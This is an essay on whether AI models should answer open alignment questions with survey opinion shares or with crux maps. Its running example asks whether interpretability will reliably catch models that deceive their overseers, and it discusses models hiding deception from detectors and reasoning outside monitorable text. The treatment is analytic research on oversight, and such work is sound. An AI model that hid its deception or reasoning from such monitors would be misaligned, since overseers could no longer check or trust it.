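# Crux maps and opinion shares in AI answers to open alignment questions

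## Two ways an AI can answer an open alignment question

When experts disagree about a question, an AI assistant can answer it in at least two ways. It can report the fraction of a named group that holds each conclusion. Each fraction is an opinion share, and together they form the opinion distribution. Or it can give a crux map, which lists the claims the disagreement depends on (its cruxes), how each one affects the conclusion, and what evidence would change a person's mind about it. The choice between these formats matters most where no experiment or proof is likely to settle the disagreement soon, as in much of AI alignment research.

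AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to check whether they do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its *Alignment* page that its alignment team trains models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and tests whether they stay that way in many circumstances.

Some of this work produces a score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covered ten known failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and used 28 human researchers as a baseline. The paper limits its conclusions to tasks of that sort, and even for those it treats the benchmarks as proxies for how a model would behave in real use.

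Other questions have no score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls them fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Measuring alignment is one such task. Nobody can safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm to see whether it does, so researchers measure proxies, such as honesty, and have to argue that these stand for alignment. The paper also counts steering research as a fuzzy task, which means deciding which directions deserve effort and whether the field is pursuing a wide enough range of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, similarly distinguishes work that experiments or formal methods can check from what he calls conceptual alignment research.

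### Will interpretability catch a deceptive model?

One prominent open question is whether interpretability, the reading of a model's internal workings, will become reliable enough to be a primary defence against models that deceive their overseers. It is the ultimate question here, the one the cruxes are meant to help answer.

The case for interpretability is that training produces a model's billions of internal numbers, and no programmer writes the steps by which they yield an answer. Studying a model's behaviour helps, but a deceptive model's behaviour is misleading. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The field had made some progress by then. Sparse autoencoders could pick out combinations of artificial neurons that matched recognisable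 concepts, and Anthropic had found over 30 million of these in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years the field would have a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, which he called an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

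A month later, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, published a sceptical reply, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). In it he gave up a view he had once held. He agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but argued that the optimists hold those tests to a stricter standard than their own tools, which also make errors and can always miss something. He expected neither approach to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and recommended a portfolio of imperfect defences that includes interpretability. He made a large exception for what great numbers of AI researchers might discover, which he did not feel able to forecast.

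The two men disagree partly because they use different standards. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool could meet Anthropic's 2027 goal, which required only detecting most problems in a model, and still fall far short of that.

Events since then have not clearly favoured either side. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later, shifting from a long-term agenda of fully understanding how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). These moves seem to support the sceptics, but Lindsey also reports that the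 main alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is getting weaker. Nanda had rated this monitoring as easier to benefit from than interpretability, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that trend continues, overseers may have to rely on interpretability whether or not it is ready.

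### The same question in two formats

Suppose a user puts the question to an assistant. Both of the following answers are made up, as is every figure in them. Here is one in opinion shares:

> In a survey of 200 alignment researchers, 25% expected interpretability to become reliable enough within ten years to be a primary defence against deceptive models. Another 55% expected it to remain one useful layer among several, and 20% expected it to add little. Among respondents who work on interpretability, 40% gave the first answer.

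And here is one in cruxes:

> The disagreement depends mainly on two claims: that deception detectors built on one model will keep working on its successors, and that models will not learn during training to hide deception from such detectors. Someone who now gives the hopeful answer a 20% chance might move to 45% if convinced that the first claim is true and to 5% if convinced that it is false. For the second claim, the figures might be 35% and 10%. The first claim would gain support if detectors frozen before a new model was trained caught 99% of the deceptions planted in it, and the second if detection rates did not fall after long training on tasks that reward deception.

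An assistant needs a survey to report opinion shares, and its answer is only as reliable as the survey's sample and question wording. A crux map requires an analysis of the arguments, which may describe the technical issues correctly and still be wrong about what shapes people's opinions.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

The vocabulary comes from Duncan Sabien's exposition of a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit, teaches at its reasoning workshops. In Sabien's example, two people disagree about A, the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms. Together they look for a second statement, B, on which they also disagree, such that the supporter of uniforms would give up A if B turned out to be false and the opponent would accept A if B turned out to be true. Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms smooth out class distinctions, because they make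 it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The supporter believes this and the opponent thinks it naive.

A claim is a crux for a person if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion, wholly or by a stated amount. A double crux is a crux for both sides of a disagreement, in opposite directions. The definition includes "by a stated amount" because people often differ in confidence without holding opposite beliefs. CFAR's instructions count it as a disagreement when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. Disagreements over forecasts like the one about interpretability are mostly of this kind.

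Sabien regards finding a double crux as progress even before anyone has settled it. The two people still disagree about B, but they now agree that whether A is true depends on B, and they can look at evidence together. B should therefore be more concrete than A and easier to check. If it isn't, they can look for a C on which B depends, and then a D, until they reach something that research or an experiment could answer.

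Whether a claim is a crux depends on the person as well as the topic. If the opponent had objected to uniforms only because of their cost, the claim about class distinctions would have been a crux only for the supporter. The interpretability debate has a real example. Models that hide their thoughts are an obvious worry for anyone building a detector, and the second claim in the made-up answer treats this as a crux. But Nanda argues that deep problems would prevent very confident conclusions even if models could not deliberately obfuscate their thinking. For him, the second claim is one consideration among others, and persuading him of it probably wouldn't change his conclusion much.

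The claim about successor models looks more like a crux for Nanda. A reader of his post pointed to simple classifiers that had reportedly detected strategic deception from a model's internal activity with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if such detectors got past 99% in unfamiliar conditions on new generations of models, so that result should change his mind. Amodei's essay doesn't name a result that would make him withdraw his bet, so it is harder to tell whether the claim is a crux for him too, which would make it a double crux.

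Some disagreements lack this structure, and critics of the technique think most serious ones do. Sabien himself acknowledges that someone might have about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Both formats closely resemble ideas in research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models represent the variety of human views and not only their average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

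Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question *x*, written W(*x*), is the set of its reasonable answers. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers the whole window, which a single response can do by combining the reasonable answers.

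Under steerable pluralism, a model should answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects the perspective someone specifies, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought. For example, if a user asks for the case against relying on interpretability as a committed sceptic would put it, a steerable model would make that case without softening it into a compromise.

Distributional pluralism is about frequencies. The developer picks a population, and the model should be as likely to give each answer as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

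P_M(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ P_H(*y* | *x*, *g*)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and P_H is the frequency of that answer among the people in group *g*. They illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, then a model that gets the question a hundred times should favour broad expansion in about fifty of its replies.

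This property belongs to many replies taken together, but an ordinary user sees only one. An opinion-share answer states the distribution in words, so a single reply tells the user what they could otherwise learn only by asking repeatedly. A model that always recites the same percentages does not strictly satisfy the definition, because people in a population give their own answers rather than quoting a poll of the group. But reciting the percentages and satisfying the definition both require a named group and a record of what its members think. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whose views a general-purpose model should match, and that many open-ended questions have no data on how often people give each answer.

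A crux map is a form of Overton answer. It covers the reasonable positions by giving the reasons that lead to them, whereas a plain Overton answer might only list them. In the made-up example, each of the two claims can be true or false, and a reader who decides what to believe about both ends up at one of the positions in the debate. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) describe a similar idea in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They want an Overton answer to show where each perspective applies, with its trade-offs and uncertainties, and they consider it a benefit that such answers state the reasons behind reasonable disagreement. But the reward they used to train their models measures only how many of a reference set of perspectives an answer covers, how distinct those perspectives are, and whether the format is right. A crux map also identifies evidence that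 would move someone from one perspective to another, which this reward gives no credit for.

The map still has to pass the Overton test. Every reasonable position should follow from some combination of answers to the cruxes. If the map omits the grounds for a position, it omits the position too, however neutral the wording. A map can also make a fringe view look as respectable as a well-supported one. To avoid this false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each reasonable answer. That support can be an opinion share, so an assistant may well use both formats in one reply.

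Researchers have studied Overton answers much less than the alternatives. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and a human group to measure it against. They counted these as 38 entries because some papers fit more than one category. Four entries concerned Overton pluralism, compared with 16 for steerable pluralism and 18 for distributional pluralism. There is probably even less direct evidence about crux maps.

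Two questions remain to be tested. The first is whether crux maps keep researchers pursuing a wider range of approaches than opinion shares do. They might, because a student who reads that only a quarter of researchers believe in an approach may drop it, while a student who reads what would have to be true for it to work may see an experiment worth running. But a map with two cruxes could just as easily lead every student to run the same two experiments.

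People may also dispute the cruxes themselves. A contested crux is a proposed crux whose meaning, evidence or bearing on the conclusion is in dispute. Nanda's position provides an example. If an assistant told him that the debate depends on whether models can hide their thoughts, it would be describing other people's disagreement.

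## What a share of opinion tells the reader and what it hides

An assistant that reports opinion shares does not have to decide what a disagreement depends on, so it cannot pick the wrong cruxes. Opinion shares also require less expertise from the reader. Most people who wonder whether interpretability will catch a deceptive model cannot assess the experiments themselves, but they can treat the opinions of people who can as evidence. A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 shows how strong such evidence can be. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

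Shares also show whether a view is marginal, which even insiders can get wrong. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, explained in *Community polls on alignment controversies* that it began polling the alignment community partly because people gave it wildly different accounts of where opinion stood. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its large survey of AI researchers, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it wiping out humanity. The researchers' answers disproved this, though AI Impacts does not regard them as reliable forecasts.

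Finally, anyone can check a reported share against the survey it came from. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the institute had asked a different question: what percentage of its panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The post noted that a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. One of the report's authors at first defended the wording, but the institute had corrected it by early December. Errors in a crux map are harder to catch this way because there is no questionnaire to compare the map with.

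### Surveys of AI and alignment researchers

There is no list of all alignment researchers to sample from at random, so surveys either cover a broader group or rely on whoever happens to take part.

In 2023 AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It invited everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. The invitation did not mention risk. The survey asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording varied slightly between respondents, and the median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so a higher response rate among worried researchers cannot explain the result. AI Impacts ran the survey again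 in 2024, but its FAQ still described those results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers predate today's models by three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent. Its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys meant to capture the full range of expert and public views. The institute looked for the experts whom policymakers and business leaders would be most likely to consult, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 of them: 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely it was that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the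 end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. The expert median implies an opinion share, since half of the experts gave at least 62%.

CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* comes closest to the question about interpretability. It first polled a panel of 14 researchers in private, then let anyone vote on the Effective Altruism Forum. The public round drew 1,444 votes over 15 polls, or about 96 per poll. In that round, 84% of voters agreed with the statement "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". The panel was nearly balanced, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

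The poll does not show that 84% of alignment researchers expect interpretability to fail. The voters selected themselves, and some came from a popular blog whose author had shared the poll. The panel leaned heavily towards people who study the risk of suffering on a vast scale, and one commenter counted about five of the 14 who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. The statement is also about what deceptive AIs will be able to do, so someone with Nanda's views could agree with it and still want interpretability as one layer of defence.

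A share can change greatly depending on which group is asked. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers and engineers and got 111 replies. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement with the claim that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while academics averaged 2.93. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so the overall figures mostly reflect everyone else. Shares also differ between groups outside the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that asked, in identical words, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard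 undergraduates in 2024.

The wording of a question matters at least as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the full results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of every occupation being automated by 2116, although an occupation might seem to be just a set of tasks. One commenter on CaML's polls did not know how to answer them because the answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms.

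### Small samples

Suppose an assistant reports that 60% of 22 interpretability researchers expect the field to succeed. If the 22 are a random sample of a much larger group, the usual 95% interval for the share in that group is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 22, the margin is 20 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 80%. The data fit a mostly pessimistic field almost as well as one in which optimists outnumber pessimists by four to one. The same formula gives a margin of about 2 points for the 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey and about 9 points for the roughly 125 alignment researchers surveyed in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024).

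An assistant advising a new researcher would want survey results on specific research directions, but samples shrink quickly at that level of detail. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 took part. Each rated only areas they knew. The top-ranked area, how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored a perfect 5.00 for importance, but only three people rated it. If only 37% of all specialists in an area would give it the top mark, three chosen at random would still all do so about one time in twenty. In a list of around a hundred areas, a few such flukes are likely, and ranking the areas by score moves them to the top. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their results are only directional, but a reader who sees the ranking without the numbers of raters would not know that.

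These intervals also cover only random sampling error, not the possibility that people who answer surveys think differently from people who ignore them. About nine out of ten of those invited to take O'Brien's survey ignored it.

### Shared sources

Even a survey of every alignment researcher, which would have no sampling error, could be weak evidence about whether interpretability will work. Condorcet's 98% depends on people making their errors independently, and researchers who attend the same courses, read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues will tend to make the same errors.

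Statisticians express this with an effective sample size. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of n such people's estimates is then as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. The formula follows from the variance of an average. Without correlation this variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but each pair of people whose errors are correlated adds some of it back, and a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 people with a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the effective sample size is 4.8.

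Asking more people hardly helps. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here, so a poll of ten thousand similar researchers would be no more informative than a poll of five independent ones. If five independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only about 68% of the time.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, since these surveys do not report how strongly respondents' errors are correlated. There is reason to expect some correlation, because most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. If researchers also move towards a majority they have seen reported, ρ will rise further. Still, if a hundred researchers accept a claim because they have all read the same sound experiment, they may well be right. The reader should then give the claim as much weight as one experiment deserves, and a description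 of that experiment would be more useful than the number of researchers who agree.

### Lost reasons

Shares of opinion don't show why people hold their views, and so what might change them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, distinguishes between their disagreements about who is vulnerable to which risks, which better data could in principle settle, and those about who should be held responsible, which depend largely on values. A 60–40 split would look the same in both cases, but running a study to resolve it would make sense only in the first.

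CaML's panel averaged +0.4 on a technical question, but that number leaves out the members' reasoning. One member thought interpretability tools would hold up unless developers applied strong training pressure against them or let a model influence the training of its successors. Another expected an arms race between the tools and the models. The first view is close to a crux, and a developer could act on it.

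A share can sometimes even conflict with what most people think about the reasons. In the made-up crux map for interpretability, claim P is that deception detectors built on one model will keep working on its successors, and claim Q is that models will not learn during training to hide deception from the detectors. Three researchers agree that interpretability can be a primary defence if and only if P and Q both hold.

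| | Accepts P | Accepts Q | Accepts the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is contradictory even though each researcher's views are consistent. Two of the three accept P, two accept Q, and two reject what follows from P and Q together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent collective judgements if it must handle any set of consistent individual opinions, count everyone equally, and treat every claim in the same way.

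The opinion share for the conclusion is one in three. It would also be one in three in a second group where one researcher accepts both claims and the other two reject both. If an experiment then convinced everyone that P is true, researcher 3 in the first group, who already accepts Q, would accept the conclusion and give it a majority. In the second group, nobody would change their mind about the conclusion. A funder deciding whether to pay for the experiment would want to know which group the field resembles, and the share doesn't show this.

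The dilemma also affects crux maps. An assistant might write that interpretability can be a primary defence if P and Q both hold, that most researchers accept P, and that most accept Q. Every statement would be true, but nearly any reader would conclude that most researchers are optimistic, which is false of the three in the table. The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose each researcher gives a claim 90% if they accept it and 10% if they reject it, and all three treat P and Q as independent. Their probabilities for the conclusion are then 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. Multiplying the average probabilities for P and Q, about 63% each, gives 40% instead.

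An assistant could avoid the false impression by reporting how many people hold each combination of answers. Two cruxes give only four combinations, but five give 32, and a panel of 14 people would leave most of those empty. The assistant could instead leave out majorities and give only the evidence on each crux. That avoids the dilemma but doesn't help readers who wanted an expert opinion because they couldn't weigh the evidence themselves. Any answer that combines shares with cruxes has to choose between these drawbacks, or at least state the share for the conclusion next to the shares for the cruxes.

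### Chance and ignorance in one number

Many surveys ask each expert for a probability rather than a yes or no, but a single probability can also hide information. Lohn (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). P(doom) is slang for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, based on the visible sides. But only one side in six is known to have a star, so the evidence in favour supports a figure of just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to be blank, so as many as 4/6 could have a star, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance about the hidden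 sides. If all six sides were visible, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number, though the roll would still be random.

Lohn splits an expert's view behind a forecast into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert who says 25% could therefore hold the view [0.25, 0.75, 0], a confident judgement that catastrophe is unlikely, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], an admission of knowing almost nothing. In one earlier study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have had the same C, 0.0005, and differed only in N and I.

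Some of the polls have this problem in a simpler form. CaML acknowledges that its scale could not distinguish neutral respondents from unsure ones. The panel's near-even average on interpretability might reflect well-informed researchers who think the evidence is balanced, or researchers who have no idea.

Keeping ignorance separate also changes how to combine experts' estimates. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts have Beliefs in catastrophe of 0.045 and 0.06, and each is 70% ignorant. If they reached their views independently, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a combined Belief of 0.078, higher than either, because each adds evidence. If both have only read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging, which gives 0.052. He admits that the rules can produce different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that asking experts for Beliefs still requires them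 to quantify something nobody knows.

The main defence of probabilities is that people can score them. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.56 if the event happens and 0.06 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really think. Over many questions, readers can use the scores to see whose forecasts deserve trust, which they can't do with a poll of agreement with vague statements.

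Forecasters have used scores in this way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about long-term risks from 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly checks predictions about AI in 2025. The combined forecasts were about right on benchmark scores but too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue.

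Scoring forecasts only partly answers Lohn. Nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time for the score to be useful, and accuracy on benchmarks may be a poor guide to accuracy on catastrophes. Even when a question resolves, the two experts who said 25% get the same score, though one knew far more. That difference matters before the question resolves, because a single good experiment might move the less informed expert to 5% or 60%, while the other has little left to learn.

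## How cruxes are found in arguments and model outputs

Besides interviewing experts, researchers can look for cruxes in existing arguments in four ways. A person can read the arguments and map them by hand. A language model can look for the claim that best divides a group of speakers, compare the premises of opposing arguments, or compare many of its own answers to one question. None of these four methods directly tests whether anyone would change their mind, so they produce only candidate cruxes.

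### Maps drawn by hand

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) published a diagram of claims that alignment researchers disagreed about. They thought the field still had not clearly explained the reasons for favouring one argument about AI risk over another. They drew on the posts, papers and discussions they had come across, and included an idea if it was closely related to the danger of AI systems working against humans and someone had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible.

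The notes to the diagram list 15 hypotheses, most phrased as yes-or-no questions. One is whether current machine learning techniques can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without fundamental changes. The authors define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Arrows, some labelled Yes, No or Defer, connect the hypotheses to one another, to ways things could go wrong, and to research approaches.

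One route through the diagram starts with whether the first AGI will behave like a single goal-directed agent. Readers who think it will have more reason to expect a catastrophic failure that is extremely hard to anticipate, and so to want something close to a proof that a system is aligned, while those who think it won't have more reason to believe developers can correct problems as they appear. Someone choosing a research project needs to see how a crux connects to an approach like this, and none of the automated methods below shows that. The map can also show that people make the same choice for different reasons. Some do foundational research because they doubt that current techniques will scale to AGI, and others because they think aligning an AGI will take deep insights into intelligence whether or not those techniques scale.

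Cottier and Shah describe the arrows in their diagram as flows of evidence or soft relations and put no numbers on them, so a reader can see that a hypothesis bears on a conclusion but not by how much. In October 2021 a commenter began rebuilding the diagram in belief-network software to add probabilities, then paused to ask whether the two-year-old map was still relevant to anyone's plans.

The map also omits, by design, claims that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This makes sense for a map of disagreements within the field, but an outsider who rejects the orthogonality thesis will not find their objection on it. An assistant that used the map to answer that person would leave out the claim they dispute.

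Readers also noticed that the map does not cover how soon AGI will arrive or the risk that people will misuse it, and that nearly all of its hypotheses are technical. One commenter proposed adding the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default, because a plan to correct problems as they appear depends on people correcting them. One of the map's authors agreed that this "seems like a real crux".

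Even the choice of arrows depends partly on layout. When a reader asked about one arrow, an author replied that they were no longer certain why it was there, and that an alternative connection was not strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Another reader found no arrow from advanced AI services to correcting problems along the way, although better tools would presumably help with that. A missing arrow could therefore mean that the authors saw no connection, saw a weak one, or ran out of room.

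### Claims that divide a group of speakers

Talk to the City uses language models to summarise what many people have said about a subject. In the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), its developers call it an alpha-stage tool that is still changing rapidly. It sorts comments into topics, extracts each speaker's claims and links every claim to an exact quotation. Its standard reports list the most common ideas first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that looks for the biggest disagreements instead. The prototype was tested on essays about AI by people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses that fear.

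For each topic, the prototype gives a language model the list of claims with the speakers' names attached. The model has to write one new statement, the "crux claim", that would split the speakers as evenly as possible into those who agree and those who disagree. It also assigns each speaker to a side and explains its reasoning. The software then records each speaker's position on each crux claim as 0.5 for agreement, 1 for disagreement and 0 for no known opinion.

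The last step is a "controversy matrix", which scores each pair of crux claims. Each speaker adds 0 to a pair's score if they agree with both claims or disagree with both, 1 if they agree with one and disagree with the other, and 0.5 if their opinion on either is unknown. The highest-scoring pairs are supposed to be the ones on which opinions diverge most.

The invented example below reuses claims P (deception detectors will keep working on successor models) and Q (models will not learn to hide deception from the detectors). Both must hold for interpretability to be a primary defence. The example also adds claim R (AI companies should publish their interpretability tools).

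| Speaker | P | Q | R | Expects interpretability to be a primary defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Yes |
| Ben | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees | No |
| Chloe | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees | No |
| Dev | Disagrees | Unknown | Disagrees | No |

P and R both split the speakers two against two, so they are equally good crux claims if judged by how evenly they split the speakers. But R is not a crux for the conclusion, because whether the tools work doesn't depend on who can download them. Q splits the speakers less evenly, one against two, but it is the only claim separating Ben from Ana, and if Ben changed his mind about it, he would change his mind about interpretability. The post describes crux claims as ones that determine which side of a debate a speaker takes. Since the prompt never mentions the debate's conclusion, it gives no basis for choosing Q over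 R.

The matrix does not correct this. The pair P and Q gets 1.5, with 1 from Ben and 0.5 from Dev. P and R gets 2, with 1 each from Ana and Chloe. Q and R gets 3.5, with 1 each from Ana, Ben and Chloe and 0.5 from Dev. The top pair, Q and R, therefore includes the claim that is irrelevant to the conclusion.

The score also depends on wording. If R were worded as "companies should keep their tools private," every speaker would switch sides on it, and the score for Q and R would drop from 3.5 to 0.5 even though nobody had changed their opinion. Missing opinions also make the score misleading, since a claim that none of the four speakers had discussed would score 2 against every other claim, the same score as P and R. This could happen in real reports, because some of the less popular topics in the prototype had two speakers or fewer.

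In the tests, one high-scoring pair consisted of the claims that superintelligent AI poses insurmountable control problems and that the benefits of AI outweigh its existential risks. Most people who accept one of these claims will reject the other, so the pair describes the two sides of the debate but reveals little about what divides them. Some crux claims were also near-duplicates.

In a more serious error, the prototype listed Katja Grace of AI Impacts as disagreeing with a crux claim and wrongly attributed to her the belief that work on making AI more capable was crucial for learning to do alignment research. That opinion appears in her essay in a list of other people's views that she was responding to. Because the tool links claims to quotations, a person could trace the mistake. Without that check, an assistant could easily have told its users that a well-known researcher held a view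 she had only quoted.

### Comparing the premises of opposing arguments

Another way to find a crux is to take two people who disagree, instead of dividing a whole group, and look for the earliest point where their arguments conflict. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to April 2025. The podcast features long interviews with researchers, executives and public figures.

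At most steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked separately on the same text, and GPT-4.1 evaluated and combined their results. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI. They then broke the summaries down into reasoning chains, each with a conclusion, the premises behind it and the links between them. They sorted the premises into five types:

- A factual premise asserts that something is or was the case.
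- A forecast asserts that something will happen.
- A causal premise asserts that one thing leads to another.
- A definitional premise fixes what a term covers.
- A moral premise asserts that something is good or bad.

People rarely state their whole argument, so the models also added premises that a chain needed to make sense. About 96% of the chains contained at least one of these implicit premises.

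On whether AI could cause human extinction, the procedure found 26 optimistic conclusions and 43 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, making 1,118 pairs, and the models found a genuine disagreement in 1,072 of them. For each of these, they listed every conflict between the two chains and picked out the root, the conflict that did not follow from any earlier one. The table compares the types of root with those expected if roots simply reflected how common each type of premise was.

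| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

Nearly two thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts. In a smaller set of 39 disagreements about AI and jobs, 59% were causal and none were moral. This matters for a crux map because research might settle a causal dispute, unlike one over values. But not every causal claim can be tested. Many of the causal disputes about extinction were at root about whether people design AI or its behaviour emerges in ways they cannot foresee. Truong and colleagues think evidence can do little to resolve the most basic of these disputes.

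The procedure can choose an unhelpful root. In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence implausible, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. The models identified the root as a conflict between LeCun's premise that people can control AI's behaviour through design and Yampolskiy's premise that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. This is barely more specific than the original disagreement. A double crux should be easier to check than the conclusion, so the search should have continued. The models also labelled this root factual, but "forecast" would fit at least as well because nobody has built superintelligence yet.

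There are also reasons to doubt the near absence of moral disagreement. Speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them, and they tended to supply premises that nobody would reject. For example, Yampolskiy's chain includes the implicit premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. Two people could agree on that and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable to cure diseases, but the models would miss that disagreement if neither person stated a view on it. An earlier study by Koçak and others found that language models tend to attribute conflicts to causal beliefs too often, which would also make moral disagreement look rarer than it is.

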